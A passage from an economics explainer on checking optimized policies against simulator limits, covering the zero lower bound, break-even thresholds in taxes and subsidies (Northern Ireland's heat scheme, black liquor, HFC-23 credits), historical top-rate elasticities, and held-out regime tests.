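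But not all of Miyamoto and colleagues' results support the model. Actual inflation rose more in normal times than at the bound, and they found no difference in Canada or the euro area, which also had periods of nearly constant rates. Harmful oil shocks probably do less damage when the central bank does not raise rates in response. It is much less certain whether these shocks generally raise output, and the earthquake is a reason to doubt that the result applies to every kind of harmful shock.

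Wieland reports John Cochrane's finding that the model's strange predictions depend on assuming that inflation is exactly on target when the fixed rate ends. If inflation instead approaches the target gradually, the same equations predict that the productivity shock lowers output.

### The case that the bound mattered little

Debortoli and colleagues found little evidence that the American economy became more volatile between 2009 and 2015. Output, inflation and long-term interest rates also responded to shocks much as they had before. If the bound had seriously weakened monetary policy, both volatility and the responses to shocks should have changed. The researchers suggest that the Federal Reserve compensated for the bound with unconventional policies, such as forward guidance.

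Another unconventional policy was buying long-term bonds to lower long-term interest rates. In simulations with the FRB/US model, Chung and colleagues estimated that these purchases helped the economy about as much as a three-percentage-point cut in the short-term rate. But they estimated that, even with the purchases, the best policy would have taken the short-term rate more than four percentage points below zero by mid-2010 if that had been possible. Unemployment would then have peaked at 9% instead of 10%. These figures depend on the model and on how policymakers weigh unemployment against inflation, but they suggest that unconventional policy made up for only part of the rate cuts the Federal Reserve could not make.

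Seven years is also a short sample, so failing to find a difference is not strong evidence that there was none. Miyamoto and colleagues did find a difference in the same country, using a different kind of shock.

If Debortoli and colleagues are right, a linear model that omitted both the bound and bond purchases could have predicted these responses fairly well, because the two omissions roughly cancelled out. Adding only the bound would have made its predictions worse. A tax simulator could have the same problem if it includes a new limit on what one part of government can do but leaves out the other measures officials would turn to.

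### Checks before trusting an optimized policy

An analyst can list the limits that matter in the real economy, such as households' borrowing limits or the number of hours in a week, and check whether the simulator includes them. Impossible results are a sign that one is missing. Harrison's model had no lower bound on interest rates, so its forecasts gave some probability to rates well below zero.

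If the simulator includes a limit, the analyst can compare how often it binds in the calibration data with how often it binds under the chosen policy. If 2% of households are at their borrowing limit in the data and 30% are under the new policy, most of the response comes from a situation that the data barely cover.

Modelers can add a missing limit, but they may need data from the new conditions. *The Empirical Implications of the Interest-Rate Lower Bound* (Gust, López-Salido and Smith, 2012) estimates a nonlinear model in which the bound binds only some of the time. Kulish, Morley and Robinson used data up to 2014 to re-estimate the Smets–Wouters model jointly with how long people expected rates to stay at zero. They had more than 20 quarters of data at the bound, while the designer of an untried tax has no such data.

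**Linearization.** Many models replace curved relationships with straight lines that are accurate only near normal conditions. They often measure changes in logarithms, which are almost the same as percentages when the changes are small. In the two-year promise above, a log change of 0.025 means about 2.5% more spending. In the eight-year promise, a log change of 0.92 could be read as 92% more spending, but it converts to about 150%. When the difference is this large, the approximation is too inaccurate to use, and the analyst needs to solve the original equations.

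Another simple test is to double the size of a policy change. If every effect exactly doubles, however large the change, the simulator has no thresholds, so its results can't show when a policy would cross one in the real economy.

An analyst can find out how much of a gain depends on a feedback loop by holding one part of the loop fixed and running the simulation again. If a business subsidy raises wages, which raise demand and so lead firms to invest more, the analyst could keep wages at today's level. For the eight-year promise, keeping expected inflation fixed cuts the rise in spending from 92% to 8%, so about nine-tenths of the projected gain depends on the loop.

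## Finding responses that appear only at extreme settings

A behavioural margin with a high fixed cost can be missing from decades of data and still decide what happens under a new policy.

Suppose someone who earns 100,000 can pay advisers 30,000 to relabel the whole amount as a type of income taxed at only 20%. If the ordinary rate is t, relabelling saves (t − 20%) × 100,000 in tax, which exceeds the advisers' fee only when t is above 50%. At a rate of 45%, relabelling would save 25,000 and cost 30,000, so nobody in this position would do it.

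At an 80% rate, relabelling saves 60,000 in tax. The person keeps 50,000 instead of 20,000, and the government collects 20,000 instead of 80,000, which is half of what it would collect at a 40% rate. But a study of rates up to 50% would find no response.

The break-even rate is 20% plus the cost as a share of income. For someone who earns a million and pays the same 30,000, it is only 23%. The largest taxpayers may therefore respond at today's rates in ways that others would only at much higher ones. *Profit Shifting of Multinational Corporations Worldwide* (2022) describes this pattern among companies. The cost of moving profits to a tax haven is largely fixed, so large multinationals do most of the shifting, and smaller companies may not find it worthwhile. There is less evidence on high rates because only nine countries had a rate above 40%.

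### When costs differ between people

Suppose many people earn 100,000 each and nobody changes how much they work. Their costs of relabelling follow a bell curve with an average of 40,000 and a standard deviation of 10,000. The elasticity in each row compares ordinary income at that row's rate with that at the rate in the row above.

| Tax rate | Share who relabel | Measured elasticity | Tax collected per person |
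|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0% | – | 20,000 |
| 30% | 0.1% | 0.01 | 30,000 |
| 40% | 2% | 0.14 | 39,500 |
| 50% | 16% | 0.82 | 45,200 |
| 60% | 50% | 2.3 | 40,000 |
| 70% | 84% | 4.0 | 27,900 |
| 80% | 98% | 4.8 | 21,400 |

An analyst who compared years with a 20% tax rate to years with a 45% rate would measure an elasticity of 0.18. If that elasticity stayed constant, people would still report 77% of their income as ordinary income at an 80% rate. In this example, they report only 2%.

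The elasticity is already 0.53 between 40% and 45%, which is a warning, but an analyst who estimates one elasticity for the whole range will miss it. The data would contain no such warning if everyone had the same cost of 30,000.

Published elasticities of taxable income range from −1.3 to 3, according to *Panel Estimation of Taxable Income Elasticities with Heterogeneity and Endogenous Budget Sets* (2025). Some of this spread could arise because different reforms pushed different numbers of people past a threshold, although the studies also differ in method. Modelling the relabelling of income separately from work and investment helps. *Profit Shifting and International Tax Reforms* (2022) does this for companies and finds that profit shifting responds more strongly to tax than real activity does.

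### Northern Ireland's heat subsidy

In November 2012 Northern Ireland began paying businesses for each kilowatt-hour of heat they produced from renewable sources, mostly by burning wood pellets. Each business would receive the payments for 20 years. If the payment is lower than the cost of producing the heat, a business gains only from heat it can use, but if the payment is higher, it can make money by heating an empty building.

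The Northern Ireland Audit Office's *Report by the Comptroller and Auditor General for Northern Ireland* (2016) explains how the Renewable Heat Incentive scheme came to pay more than the cost of fuel. In 2011 consultants suggested a payment of 4.5p per kWh for the most popular boilers and noted that pellets cost more than this. In February 2012 they raised the figure to 5.9p, based on a larger boiler. The department's business case that year gave the price of pellets as 4.39p, but still stated that the payment was below the cost of fuel.

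Great Britain's scheme had a safeguard. At first it paid small biomass boilers 7.6p per kWh for the equivalent of 1,314 hours a year at full power and 1.9p after that, as the UK government's *Table of Tariffs* sets out. The auditors compared the two schemes for a typical boiler that runs almost without a break in an empty building, using payment rates from 2015 and costs from 2016:

| Per year | Northern Ireland | Great Britain |
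|---|---|---|
| Subsidy | £51,270 | £17,712 |
| Running cost | £32,124 | £32,124 |
| Profit | £19,146 | −£14,412 |

Even the British scheme paid more than the running cost for the first 1,314 hours each year. By the auditors' figures, the profit on those hours is about £2,250 a year, which over 20 years only just covers the boiler's £45,000 price. In Northern Ireland, about 1,020 hours a year would cover it, and each further hour would add £2.20 of profit.

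Records of how businesses heated their premises before 2012 could not have shown this response, because nobody had paid them for heat. But the threshold could be worked out from the prices alone. Coghlin, O'Brien and MacLean (2020), in *The Report of the Independent Public Inquiry*, found that the consultants' spreadsheet automatically flagged the problem and calculated a two-tier payment. British officials had also described the risk in a consultation in March 2011. The consultants did not test how the owners' return would change if boilers ran for longer. An economist in the department did so in 2016 and found that running them at 50% of capacity raised the return from 12% to 73%.

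The scheme's early results were misleading too. By March 2015 it had attracted only 564 applications and spent £10 million of a £25 million budget, and the department had been looking for ways to increase demand. Word then spread that the scheme was profitable. In September 2015 the department announced that payments for new boilers would fall in November. It received 881 applications in October and November, nearly as many as in the previous three years. A simulator calibrated to the first two years would still have predicted a small response, even though its data included observations from above the threshold.

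In 2016 the auditors estimated that the scheme would cost £1.15 billion over 20 years, and the department expected a shortfall of £140 million over the next five years. Governments later cut payments to existing members as well. 4ni's *Assembly Approves Final Step To Close Non-Domestic RHI Scheme* (2026) reports that in September 2026 the Northern Ireland Assembly approved the last law needed to close the scheme.

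It is still hard to say how much heat people wasted. The auditors reported an allegation that a farmer planned to collect about £1 million for heating an empty shed, but had no clear evidence of fraud at that point. Average monthly output that qualified for payment fell by 36% between early 2017 and early 2021, according to the Northern Ireland Audit Office's *Northern Ireland Non-Domestic Renewable Heat Incentive Scheme*. Some of that drop may have come from people no longer wasting heat, but some businesses may have gone back to oil, and the early 2021 figures were from during the pandemic.

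A policy designer built to maximize renewable heat could make the same mistake. It would count heat in an empty shed as a success unless the simulator separated useful heat from wasted heat.

### Black liquor

In 2005 the United States Congress created a tax credit of 50 cents a gallon to promote alternative fuels for vehicles. Paper mills produce a dark liquid called black liquor when they turn wood into pulp, and they have burned it for energy since the 1930s. Congress changed the credit in 2007, and in September 2008 the tax authority interpreted it in a way that let the mills claim it, according to Multichannel Merchant's *Paper Makers Reaping Rewards of “Black Liquor” Tax Credit*. Some mills only had to add a little diesel to the liquor to qualify, according to Angry Bear's *The New Black Gold*.

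Suppose a mill adds one gallon of diesel, at $2, to 999 gallons of black liquor and receives a credit of about $500. Adding the diesel would be worthwhile for any credit above a fifth of a cent per gallon, so the credit was far above the break-even point from the start, and only the eligibility rules held the response back. Once the interpretation of those rules changed, a whole industry could claim the credit for fuel it was already burning.

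One company received $71 million for one month, according to IISD's *U.S. renewable energy tax credit pays pulp and paper mills*. Dead Tree Edition (2009), a trade blog, cites a congressional committee's figure of more than $2.5 billion for the first half of 2009, and later put the first nine months at about $6 billion. At 50 cents a gallon, $6 billion covers about 12 billion gallons. The IRS concluded in a memorandum of 3 June 2009 that black liquor was eligible. Later that month, the Senate Finance Committee's *Public Comments on the Prohibition on Alternative Fuel Credit* (2009) collected responses to a proposal to exclude it.

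Some mills may also have changed how they made paper. Dead Tree Edition reports that at least two switched from recycled cardboard to wood chips because of the credit, which was worth roughly $200 per ton of pulp. The evidence for such changes is mostly anecdotal.

The paper mills' own records could have revealed this margin. No amount of data on vehicle fuels could have, and a simulator of the fuel market would probably have contained no paper mills. Early in 2009 an analyst firm projected that the credit would cost $6.6 billion that year, assuming that mills would run at 85% of capacity. It later raised the estimate to $8.5 billion because the credit and rising prices had led mills to run at full capacity. The first estimate was too low but close enough to show that the credit would be extremely expensive.

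### Carbon credits for a waste gas

Factories that make the refrigerant HCFC-22 also produce HFC-23, a gas with 11,700 times the warming effect of carbon dioxide. Under the Clean Development Mechanism, a United Nations programme, factories in developing countries could destroy this gas and sell one credit for each tonne of carbon dioxide equivalent destroyed. EIA, an environmental campaign group, put the cost of destruction at €0.17 per credit and the selling price at up to 70 times that, or about €12 (EIA 2010).

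At any credit price above €0.17, a factory gains by destroying HFC-23, which was the purpose of the programme. At a much higher price, it also gains by making refrigerant that nobody wants. Suppose each kilogram of refrigerant costs €1 to make and produces 30 grams of HFC-23. Destroying that gas earns 0.351 credits, so a factory could throw the refrigerant away and still break even at a credit price of 0.17 + 1/0.351, or about €3.

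Profits from credits were up to five times those from selling the refrigerant, according to Carbon Market Watch's *HFC-23 Offsets in the Context of the EU Emissions Trading Scheme* (2010). Schneider (2011), in *Perverse incentives under the CDM*, found that factories produced significantly less HFC-23 when they could not claim credits. Total refrigerant production also seemed to depend mainly on the programme's rules. This evidence is fairly strong because it covers periods with and without the incentive.

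This does not show that the programme raised emissions overall, because the net effect also depends on how much conservative rules under-credited projects for the emissions they prevented (Munnings, Leard and Bento, 2016).

Records from before the programme showed how much HFC-23 factories made when it was worthless, but not how much more they would make if they could earn money from it. The crediting rules were based on the assumption that production would continue at about the earlier rate. An analyst could have calculated the break-even price in advance, but would have needed to consider a range of credit prices, since the market sets them. *Implications of the CDM on other Conventions* (Schneider, Graichen and Matz, 2005) examined HFC-23 destruction as early as April 2005.

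### A break-even checklist

Prices, costs and legal rules can thus reveal a threshold before anyone has crossed it. An analyst can look for others in three steps:

1. List the ways people could respond: changing the timing of income, relabelling it, moving away, evading the tax, producing something only for the subsidy, or leaving the market.
2. For each one, calculate the policy setting at which the benefit equals the cost.
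3. Compare that setting with the calibrated range and with the proposed policy.

The responses to worry about most are those that become worthwhile somewhere between the policy settings in the data and the proposed one. The table applies the steps, using invented costs, to a person who earns 100,000 in a country where the tax rate has never exceeded 45% and the policy designer proposes 80%.

| Response | Terms | Break-even tax rate | Person keeps at 80% | Government collects at 80% |
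|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pay the tax | – | – | 20,000 | 80,000 |
| Relabel | 20% tax, costs 30,000 | 50% | 50,000 | 20,000 |
| Move abroad | 30% tax there, costs 25,000 | 55% | 45,000 | 0 |
| Evade | Half are caught and pay the tax plus a 20% fine; hiding the income costs 24,000 | 60% | 28,000 on average | 48,000 on average |
| Delay income until the rate returns to 40% | Waiting costs 25,000 | 65% | 35,000 | 40,000, but later |
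| Stop working | Free time is worth 30,000 | 70% | 30,000 in value | 0 |

All of these responses are better than paying the tax at 80%, but none is worthwhile at 45%, so none would appear in the data. Whether evasion is worthwhile depends on the tax rate only because hiding income has a cost. If hiding income were free, the person would expect to lose only 60% of the tax due by evading, whatever the rate, and evasion would already be common in the data.

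The table also shows why adding only one margin is risky. Relabelling leaves the person best off at 80%, so a government might ban it. The person's next best choice is to move abroad, and the government would then collect nothing instead of 20,000.

The break-even payment for a subsidy is the cost of making one more unit that nobody needs, minus whatever it sells for. This was about 4p per kWh in Northern Ireland. The analyst should also include the cost of any equipment, as with the boilers, and the cost of qualifying for the subsidy, as with the diesel.

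The costs will usually be uncertain, so it is better to calculate a range of break-even rates. If relabelling costs between 20,000 and 45,000, the break-even rate is between 40% and 65%. A tax of 80% is above that whole range, but a tax of 50% may be below the break-even rate. It is also worth calculating the rate separately for the people with the lowest costs, because they will respond first.

The hardest step is listing the responses. Simulated workers can discover ways to reduce their tax, as they did in the AI Economist, but only by using actions the modeller gave them. Tax advisers, equipment sellers and the businesses affected are better placed to suggest new ones. Coghlin and colleagues devote a chapter to Janette O'Hagan, who tried from 2013 to 2015 to warn officials about the heat subsidy.

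### Adding a margin without data

Once an analyst has found a response that the simulator omits, a modeller can add it with a guessed cost. Leaving it out assumes that nobody will ever use it, which is usually the least plausible guess. Running the simulator with and without the response also shows how much of a policy's gain depends on omitting it.

But the guess can create a new error for the policy designer to exploit. Suppose the modeller gives everyone a relabelling cost of 30,000. The designer will choose a rate of 50%, the highest at which nobody gains by relabelling, and expect to collect 50,000 per person. If the true cost is 25,000, everyone relabels at rates above 45%, so the 50% rate collects only 20,000 per person.

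Giving people different costs removes this cliff, but the result still depends on how the costs vary. In the earlier population, 7% of people relabel at a 45% tax rate and 98% at 80%. If costs averaged 55,000 with a standard deviation of 20,000, 7% would still relabel at 45%, but only 60% would at 80%, where the government would collect about twice as much. Good data from several lower rates might distinguish the two populations if costs follow a bell curve. The simulator also needs an assumption about how long people take to learn that they can relabel. In Northern Ireland, this took more than two years.

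An analyst who cannot estimate the response can still calculate how large it would have to be to eliminate the gain. An 80% tax collects 80,000 from each person who pays it and 20,000 from each person who relabels their income. It raises more than a 40% tax, which would collect 40,000 per person, only if fewer than two-thirds of people relabel.

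## What past episodes of extreme tax rates can show

A country may have already tried a tax rate that lies outside a simulator's calibrated range. The top federal income tax rate in the United States was 77% in 1918, 25% in 1926, 79% in 1936 and 92% in 1952. If a simulator's data start in 1990 and its policy designer proposes a rate of 80%, an analyst could look to those earlier years for evidence.

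These episodes greatly changed how much people kept of an additional dollar. When the top rate rose from 82% to 92%, the amount kept fell from 18 cents to 8. Saez and colleagues describe research finding that Danish taxpayers responded disproportionately more to large jumps in the tax rate than to small ones. People may not notice a small change or may not think it worth adjusting to, so an elasticity measured from small reforms may be too low to predict the response to a large one.

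### Six American reforms

Goolsbee (1999), in *Evidence on the High-Income Laffer Curve from Six Decades of Tax Reform*, estimated the elasticity of taxable income for five reforms between 1924 and 1964. Booms and recessions during a reform also change incomes, so Goolsbee compared the very rich with the somewhat rich, whose taxes changed less. If a boom raises both groups' incomes equally, any difference in how their incomes changed should come from the tax change.

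Between 1922 and 1926, for example, the average income of people who earned more than $100,000 rose by 0.706 in logarithms, and the share they kept of the next dollar rose by 0.556. For people who earned $25,000 to $50,000, the increases were 0.347 and 0.048. The elasticity is the gap in income growth divided by the gap in the change in the share kept:

(0.706 − 0.347) / (0.556 − 0.048) = 0.71

Goolsbee's preferred estimates use all the high-income brackets at once. The last row covers the 1986 reform, which Goolsbee used to check the method against earlier studies.

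| Years compared | Top rate | Elasticity | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1922–26 | 58% to 25% | 0.59 | 0.12 |
| 1931–35 | 25% to 63% | 0.23 | 0.10 |
| 1934–38 | 63% to 79% | −0.55 | 0.22 |
| 1948–52 | 82% to 92% | 0.16 | 0.05 |
| 1962–66 | 91% to 70% | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| 1985–89 | 50% to 28% | 1.00 | 0.15 |

The standard errors make these estimates look more certain than they are. Goolsbee had no individual tax returns for the older reforms, so he estimated each row from six to nine income brackets in published tables. His method also assumes that the same people stayed at the top and that incomes within each bracket follow a standard statistical distribution.

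The negative estimate for 1934–38 is more likely the result of other changes in those years than a sign that higher taxes led people to report more income. The government stepped up enforcement and raised the corporate tax, which gave business owners less reason to keep income inside a company. In a published comment on the paper, Lawrence Katz added that the highest incomes may have recovered fastest from the Depression.

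Goolsbee also followed the pay of individual executives, counting only salaries and bonuses. The estimates ranged from −0.59 to 0.28 for 1934–38 and from −0.36 to 0.22 for 1971–72, when the top rate on earnings fell from 70% to 50%. Katz pointed out that salaries and bonuses made up just 38% of chief executives' pay at large manufacturers in 1955–63, so most of the response could have been in the other 62%.

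Romer and Romer (2014), in *The Incentive Effects of Marginal Tax Rates*, studied the whole period between the world wars instead of a few pairs of years, and also found a small effect. According to an earlier draft, *The Effects of Marginal Tax Rates* (2011), they divided the richest 0.05% of households, about 25,000 tax returns a year, into ten slices by income. They compared how each slice's income changed from 1919 to 1941 with how new laws changed the share it kept.

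The estimated elasticity was 0.19, with a margin of error of about 0.06. Allowing two more years for people to respond raised it to 0.27. The estimate for 1923–32, when the rules on capital gains and corporate tax were stable, was 0.38. Both figures fall outside the main estimate's margin of error, so that margin leaves out much of the uncertainty. But none of the estimates comes close to the 1.00 that Goolsbee found for 1986.

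Dividends and interest provided about 60% of these households' income, and wages provided only 15 to 20%. The estimate therefore mostly describes investors, and it would be a poor test of a simulator whose agents can choose only their working hours.

### A small elasticity at a very high rate

Goolsbee describes most of these responses as modest, as do Romer and Romer. Even a modest elasticity can make a rate above 90% lose revenue, because at that level a small increase in the rate removes a large part of what people keep. The revenue-maximizing flat tax rate is 1/(1 + e), where e is the elasticity, so a rate of 80% is too high to maximize revenue if the elasticity is above 0.25, and a rate of 92% is too high if it is above 0.09.

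The 92% rate applied only to the highest incomes, so the top-bracket formula, 1/(1 + a × e), is more suitable. Here a measures how quickly top incomes thin out, and it was about 2.1 based on Goolsbee's income tables for 1952. With the estimated elasticity (e) of 0.16, the formula gives a revenue-maximizing top rate of about 75%. If both figures are right, the government would have collected more from the very rich at 75% than at 92%, even though they responded only weakly to tax rates.

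### Few payers, shelters and timing

Very few people paid the highest rates. The 77% rate in 1918 applied only to income above $1 million, and 67 people earned that much. In 1948, 564 tax returns reported income above $500,000. A modern 80% rate might start much lower and reach doctors, lawyers and managers, who have different options from people living on dividends.

The tax system of the 1950s to 1970s also had many exclusions and loopholes. William Gale argued in the discussion of Goolsbee's paper that these made the top rates easy to avoid. If people had already sheltered all the income they could, neither raising the rate from 82% to 92% nor cutting it from 91% to 70% would have had much further effect.

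Katz suggested that people might rearrange their finances mainly when rates are between about 40% and 60%, because sheltering income has fixed costs. The two largest estimates in the table fit this idea, since both come from cuts that lowered the top rate from 50% or more to below 30%. If Katz is right, the low elasticities at very high rates are real, but they do not apply to raising a top rate from 40% to 80%.

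Evidence on the 1964 tax cut is consistent with Katz's suggestion. According to Saez and colleagues, the cut lowered the average marginal rate of the richest 0.01% from about 80% to 65%, which raised the amount they kept from each additional dollar by 75%. Yet their share of national income stayed flat well into the 1970s. Either they did not respond to taxes at all, or a 65% rate was still high enough to keep their tax shelters worthwhile.

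A response to a tax change can look large because people move income from one year to another. Bill Clinton won the 1992 election after promising to raise top tax rates, and many executives cashed in stock options before the end of that year. Saez and colleagues find an elasticity of 0.45 for the top 1% when they compare 1992 with 1993, but a negative one when they compare 1991 with 1994. Goolsbee's data on executives give a short-run elasticity above 1, which falls to a third or less after a year. A simulator calibrated only to 1992 and 1993 would model a one-time shift as a permanent change in behaviour.

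A comparison over four years can miss slow responses, such as a change of career or a business that someone never starts. Saez and colleagues put the best available estimates of the elasticity of taxable income between 0.12 and 0.40, but consider none of them convincing for the long run. Reynolds (2021), of the Cato Institute, argues that very high rates would not be optimal because of their effects on long-term growth in the economy and the tax base. Romer and Romer looked for such effects between the wars. They found no clear effect of tax rates on machinery production or commercial construction, but did find some sign that tax cuts led people to set up more companies. They call this evidence tentative because the Depression and rearmament affected investment much more than taxes did.

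Other methods produce larger estimates of the response. In *Marginal Tax Rates and Income*, Mertens (2013) used data from 1950 to 2010 and tried to isolate American tax changes that were not reactions to the state of the economy. The estimated effects were large for the reported incomes of the top 1% and of people below them. Saez and colleagues' comparisons, by contrast, showed hardly any response to the 1980s reforms among the 9% of taxpayers just below the top 1%. The dispute is therefore partly about method, so more data on the same reforms may not settle it.

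### When one person's raise is another's loss

Even a correct elasticity does not show where the extra income comes from. *Optimal Taxation of Top Labor Incomes* (Piketty, Saez and Stantcheva, 2014) distinguishes three responses to a lower top rate: people may work more, stop avoiding tax, or bargain harder for pay. A chief executive who keeps 9 cents of the next dollar has little reason to fight for a raise, but one who keeps 65 cents has more. If the executive's work is unchanged, the raise comes out of what shareholders or other employees would have received.

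In the working-paper version of their study, Piketty, Saez and Stantcheva (2011) compared top tax rates with the income share of the top 1% in 18 rich countries from 1960 to 2010. In the United States, the share of each additional dollar that top earners kept after tax rose from 15% to 65%, while the top 1%'s share of national income rose from about 8% to about 18%. If lower taxes caused the whole increase, the elasticity of top incomes with respect to the share kept is about 0.5. Across all the countries, this elasticity was below 0.2 for 1960–80 and between 0.6 and 0.8 for 1981–2010. It was close to zero in Japan, Sweden and Italy.

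Their preferred split of the 0.5 is 0.2 for work, nothing for avoidance and 0.3 for bargaining. Bargaining gains do not add to total income, so the government should ignore that part of the response when it calculates what a higher rate would cost. With a = 1.5, the best top rate is then

(1 + 1.5 × 0.3) / (1 + 1.5 × 0.5) = 83%

If the whole 0.5 came from work, the numerator would be 1 and the best top rate would be 57%. Two simulators could therefore reproduce the reported incomes of the rich equally well and still lead to best top rates 26 points apart.

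The evidence for bargaining is suggestive. Countries that cut their top rates did not grow faster, and American executives received more pay for good luck, such as a boom in their whole industry, when top rates were low. But Piketty and colleagues acknowledge that richer people may have used their influence to obtain lower taxes, so causation could run the other way. The growth comparison is also a weak test. Piketty and colleagues calculate that if the whole elasticity of 0.5 came from extra work, doubling the share that top earners keep after tax would raise average income by about 5%. Spread over forty years, that is roughly 0.1% a year, which would be very hard to detect among everything else that affects growth.

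### The elasticity depends on the rest of the tax law

Much of the disagreement between estimates may come from differences in other parts of the tax law. Robert Hall, also commenting on Goolsbee's paper, concluded that the elasticity can be anywhere from 0 to 3 depending on what else a reform changes. The 1986 reform, for example, also restricted tax shelters, so people had to report some income they could previously hide, regardless of the tax rate.

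Saez and colleagues report two studies that measure how much the elasticity depends on tax law. Wojciech Kopczuk estimated an elasticity of 0.12 for a taxpayer with nothing to deduct. For people who itemized their deductions (listed them individually on their tax returns), he estimated about 0.42 before the 1986 reform and 0.36 after. With a = 1.5, the revenue-maximizing top rate is 85% at an elasticity of 0.12 and 61% at 0.42.

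Jonathan Gruber and Emmanuel Saez found an elasticity of 0.57 for the taxable income of high earners but 0.17 for their income before deductions. The gap suggests that people change what they deduct more readily than what they earn, though its size is uncertain because the 0.57 has a standard error of 0.30.

The tax system between the wars was simple, with few deductions and only a few pages of instructions. Romer and Romer suggest that this simplicity helps explain their low estimate of 0.19. An analyst who applies that estimate to a modern country therefore assumes that its tax system offers as few ways to avoid tax. Weak enforcement would have pushed the estimate up, since employers did not withhold tax from pay in those years and the authorities audited few returns.

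A past rate of 90% can therefore lie outside today's calibrated range even after the analyst adds it to the data. In the early 1960s, the very rich faced rates of about 80% on ordinary income and about 25% on long-term capital gains. If a policy designer now proposes 80% on both, the combination is new, because the data contain the 80% rate only alongside a much lower rate on capital gains. Checking one lever at a time could miss this, as with the low tax and generous subsidy in the earlier example.

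### Choosing an episode that matches

Before using an episode as a test, the analyst should compare its circumstances with those of the proposed policy. The table does this for a permanent 80% tax on all high incomes.

| Feature | Episode | Difference from the proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Tax base | Britain, 98% in the late 1970s | The rate applied only to investment income, and the top rate on earnings was 83% |
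| Type of taxpayer | Sweden, above 100% in 1976 | Income tax and social charges together produced this rate for some self-employed people |
| Loopholes | United States, 91% in the early 1960s | Capital gains had a much lower rate |
| Enforcement | United States, 79% in 1936 | Employers did not withhold tax, and audits were rare |
| Mobility | Any American episode | The United States taxes its citizens even when they live abroad, so leaving saves them less |
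| Duration | France, 75% on pay in 2013 and 2014 | Employers paid it on salaries above €1 million, and it lasted two years |
| Warning | Britain, 50% from April 2010 | People had about a year's notice in which to bring income forward |

None of these episodes is a close match. The French tax could show how firms postpone pay during a two-year tax, but not how many people would choose a different career if the tax were permanent. An episode can still test part of a simulator, and Britain's 50% rate would be a good test of whether simulated taxpayers bring income forward when they expect a tax rise.

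Wealth taxes can be extreme even at rates that look low. A yearly tax of 2% on an asset that returns 4% takes half the return. If the owner also pays a 45% income tax on that return, they lose 95% of it, close to Britain's 98%. But wealth taxes need their own evidence, because owners can respond by holding different assets. Saez and colleagues mention that Spain's wealth tax exempted shares in a closely held company for people who owned at least 15% of it and took a substantial part in running it. An owner with 14% therefore had a strong reason to buy a little more. An estimate from Spain would partly measure the response to this exemption, so it would be a poor guide to a wealth tax without one.

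Emigration depends just as much on local rules. Moving saves more when a neighbouring country has no such tax, and less when the old country continues to tax people who leave. An estimate from one country should not go into a simulator of another unless these rules are similar.

### Replaying an episode

Once the analyst has chosen an episode, the simulator can replay it in five steps:

1. Choose one year before the reform and one after it, both far enough away that people had little reason to shift income into or out of them.
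2. Enter the full tax law of both years, including deductions and the rates on companies and capital gains.
3. Give the agents the incomes of the earlier year, split into wages, dividends and business profits as they were then.
4. Keep the behavioural parameters at the values that the simulator uses for the proposed policy. Refitting them to the episode would turn the test into calibration.
5. Run the simulator under both sets of rules and compare the predicted change in income with the actual one.

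The last comparison should use the gap between groups, as Goolsbee does, because the simulator may not model the booms and recessions of the time. It should also cover corporate profits, capital gains and the incomes of everyone else. If the rich report less income and companies report more, the rich have probably shifted income into companies rather than worked less.

Goolsbee's figures allow a simplified replay with two simulators. Simulator A has an elasticity of 0.25 at every tax rate. In the sheltering simulator, which follows Katz's suggestion, people never change how much they earn, but the richest group hides 30% of its income whenever its marginal rate is above 50%. The table gives the change in the average income of the richest of Goolsbee's three groups relative to the least rich. The 30% figure makes the sheltering simulator match the 1922–26 row exactly, so only the other four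 rows test it.

| Years | Simulator A | Sheltering simulator | Actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1922–26 | +14% | +43% | +43% |
| 1931–35 | −13% | −30% | −17% |
| 1934–38 | −5% | 0% | +9% |
| 1948–52 | −12% | 0% | −6% |
| 1962–66 | +30% | 0% | −7% |

Simulator A does well for 1931–35 but badly for 1922–26 and 1962–66. No constant elasticity would fit every row, because matching each one exactly would take values from −0.46 to 0.71. The failure in 1962–66 is especially relevant to an 80% tax, because that period had the largest change in the table in which the richest group's rate stayed above 60%.

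The sheltering simulator is closer overall, but this is weaker support than it seems. Katz had already seen Goolsbee's results when he suggested the threshold. Also, three of the simulator's four tested predictions are that nothing happens, and a simulator in which taxes never affect anyone would make the same three.

A replay can fail even when the simulator is right. If the simplified version left out the corporate tax rise of the 1930s, the analyst should add it and try again before changing how the agents behave. But an analyst who adjusts the rules until every episode fits has used those episodes for calibration, and needs another one to test the simulator.

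The two simulators also give different projections for future tax increases. If the tax rate rises from 40% to 80%, Simulator A projects 52% more revenue. The sheltering simulator projects 40% more, because people would shelter 30% of their income and the government would collect 80% of the rest, or 56% of total income. If people could shelter 60% of their income under today's law, revenue would instead fall by 20%. Revenue rises only if they shelter less than half, and data from the 1920s cannot establish how much they could shelter now. Current tax law and the prices that advisers charge would be better evidence.

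## Holding back an unusual policy regime to test extrapolation

Old tax episodes are hard to use to test a simulator because the tax law and the taxpayers were different. An analyst can avoid some of that mismatch by using the calibration data for the test. The analyst leaves out every observation from one policy setting, called the held-out regime, fits the simulator to the rest, and compares its predictions with what people did under the held-out regime. Economists have run similar tests since the 1970s, partly to settle an argument about whether anyone can predict the effects of an untried policy.

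### Two views of untried policies

Structural modellers estimate people's preferences and specify their constraints, such as their wages and the tax rules. If a new policy changes the constraints but not the preferences, the model can predict how people will respond even though nobody has lived under the policy.

Predicting the effect of an untried policy sometimes needs no extrapolation, as Todd and Wolpin (2020) show in *The Best of Both Worlds* with a welfare benefit. Suppose a country that has never paid one plans to give $120 a week to single mothers who do not work. A mother with $100 of other weekly income and a job offer at $300 now chooses between $100 without working and $400 with the job. Under the benefit, she would choose between $220 and $400. A mother with $220 of other income and a job offer at $180 already faces that choice. If the two women are otherwise alike, the second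 one's behaviour today predicts the first one's behaviour under the benefit.

Although the benefit is new, people in the data already faced the kind of choice it creates. For a policy like this, it makes more sense to measure distance from the data by the choices people face than by the policy lever. A benefit of $290 would fall outside the data by this measure, because it is equivalent to a job paying $10 a week, which probably nobody in the data was offered.

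Other economists trust estimates only for policies similar to those in the data. They point out that structural models need formulas for preferences and for unobservable differences between people, and that modellers usually choose these formulas for convenience. Modellers also revise a model until it fits, and many different models can fit the same data. In the welfare example, some mothers may turn down the benefit out of shame, and it is impossible to tell how many from data collected before the benefit existed.

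This camp can also point to a 1986 study in which Robert Lalonde applied several standard statistical methods to a job-training programme whose effect was known from a randomized experiment. Todd and Wolpin report that the estimates varied too widely to be useful. Lalonde tested ways to evaluate an existing programme, not structural models, but his result made many economists wary of any conclusion that did not come from an experiment or something close to one.

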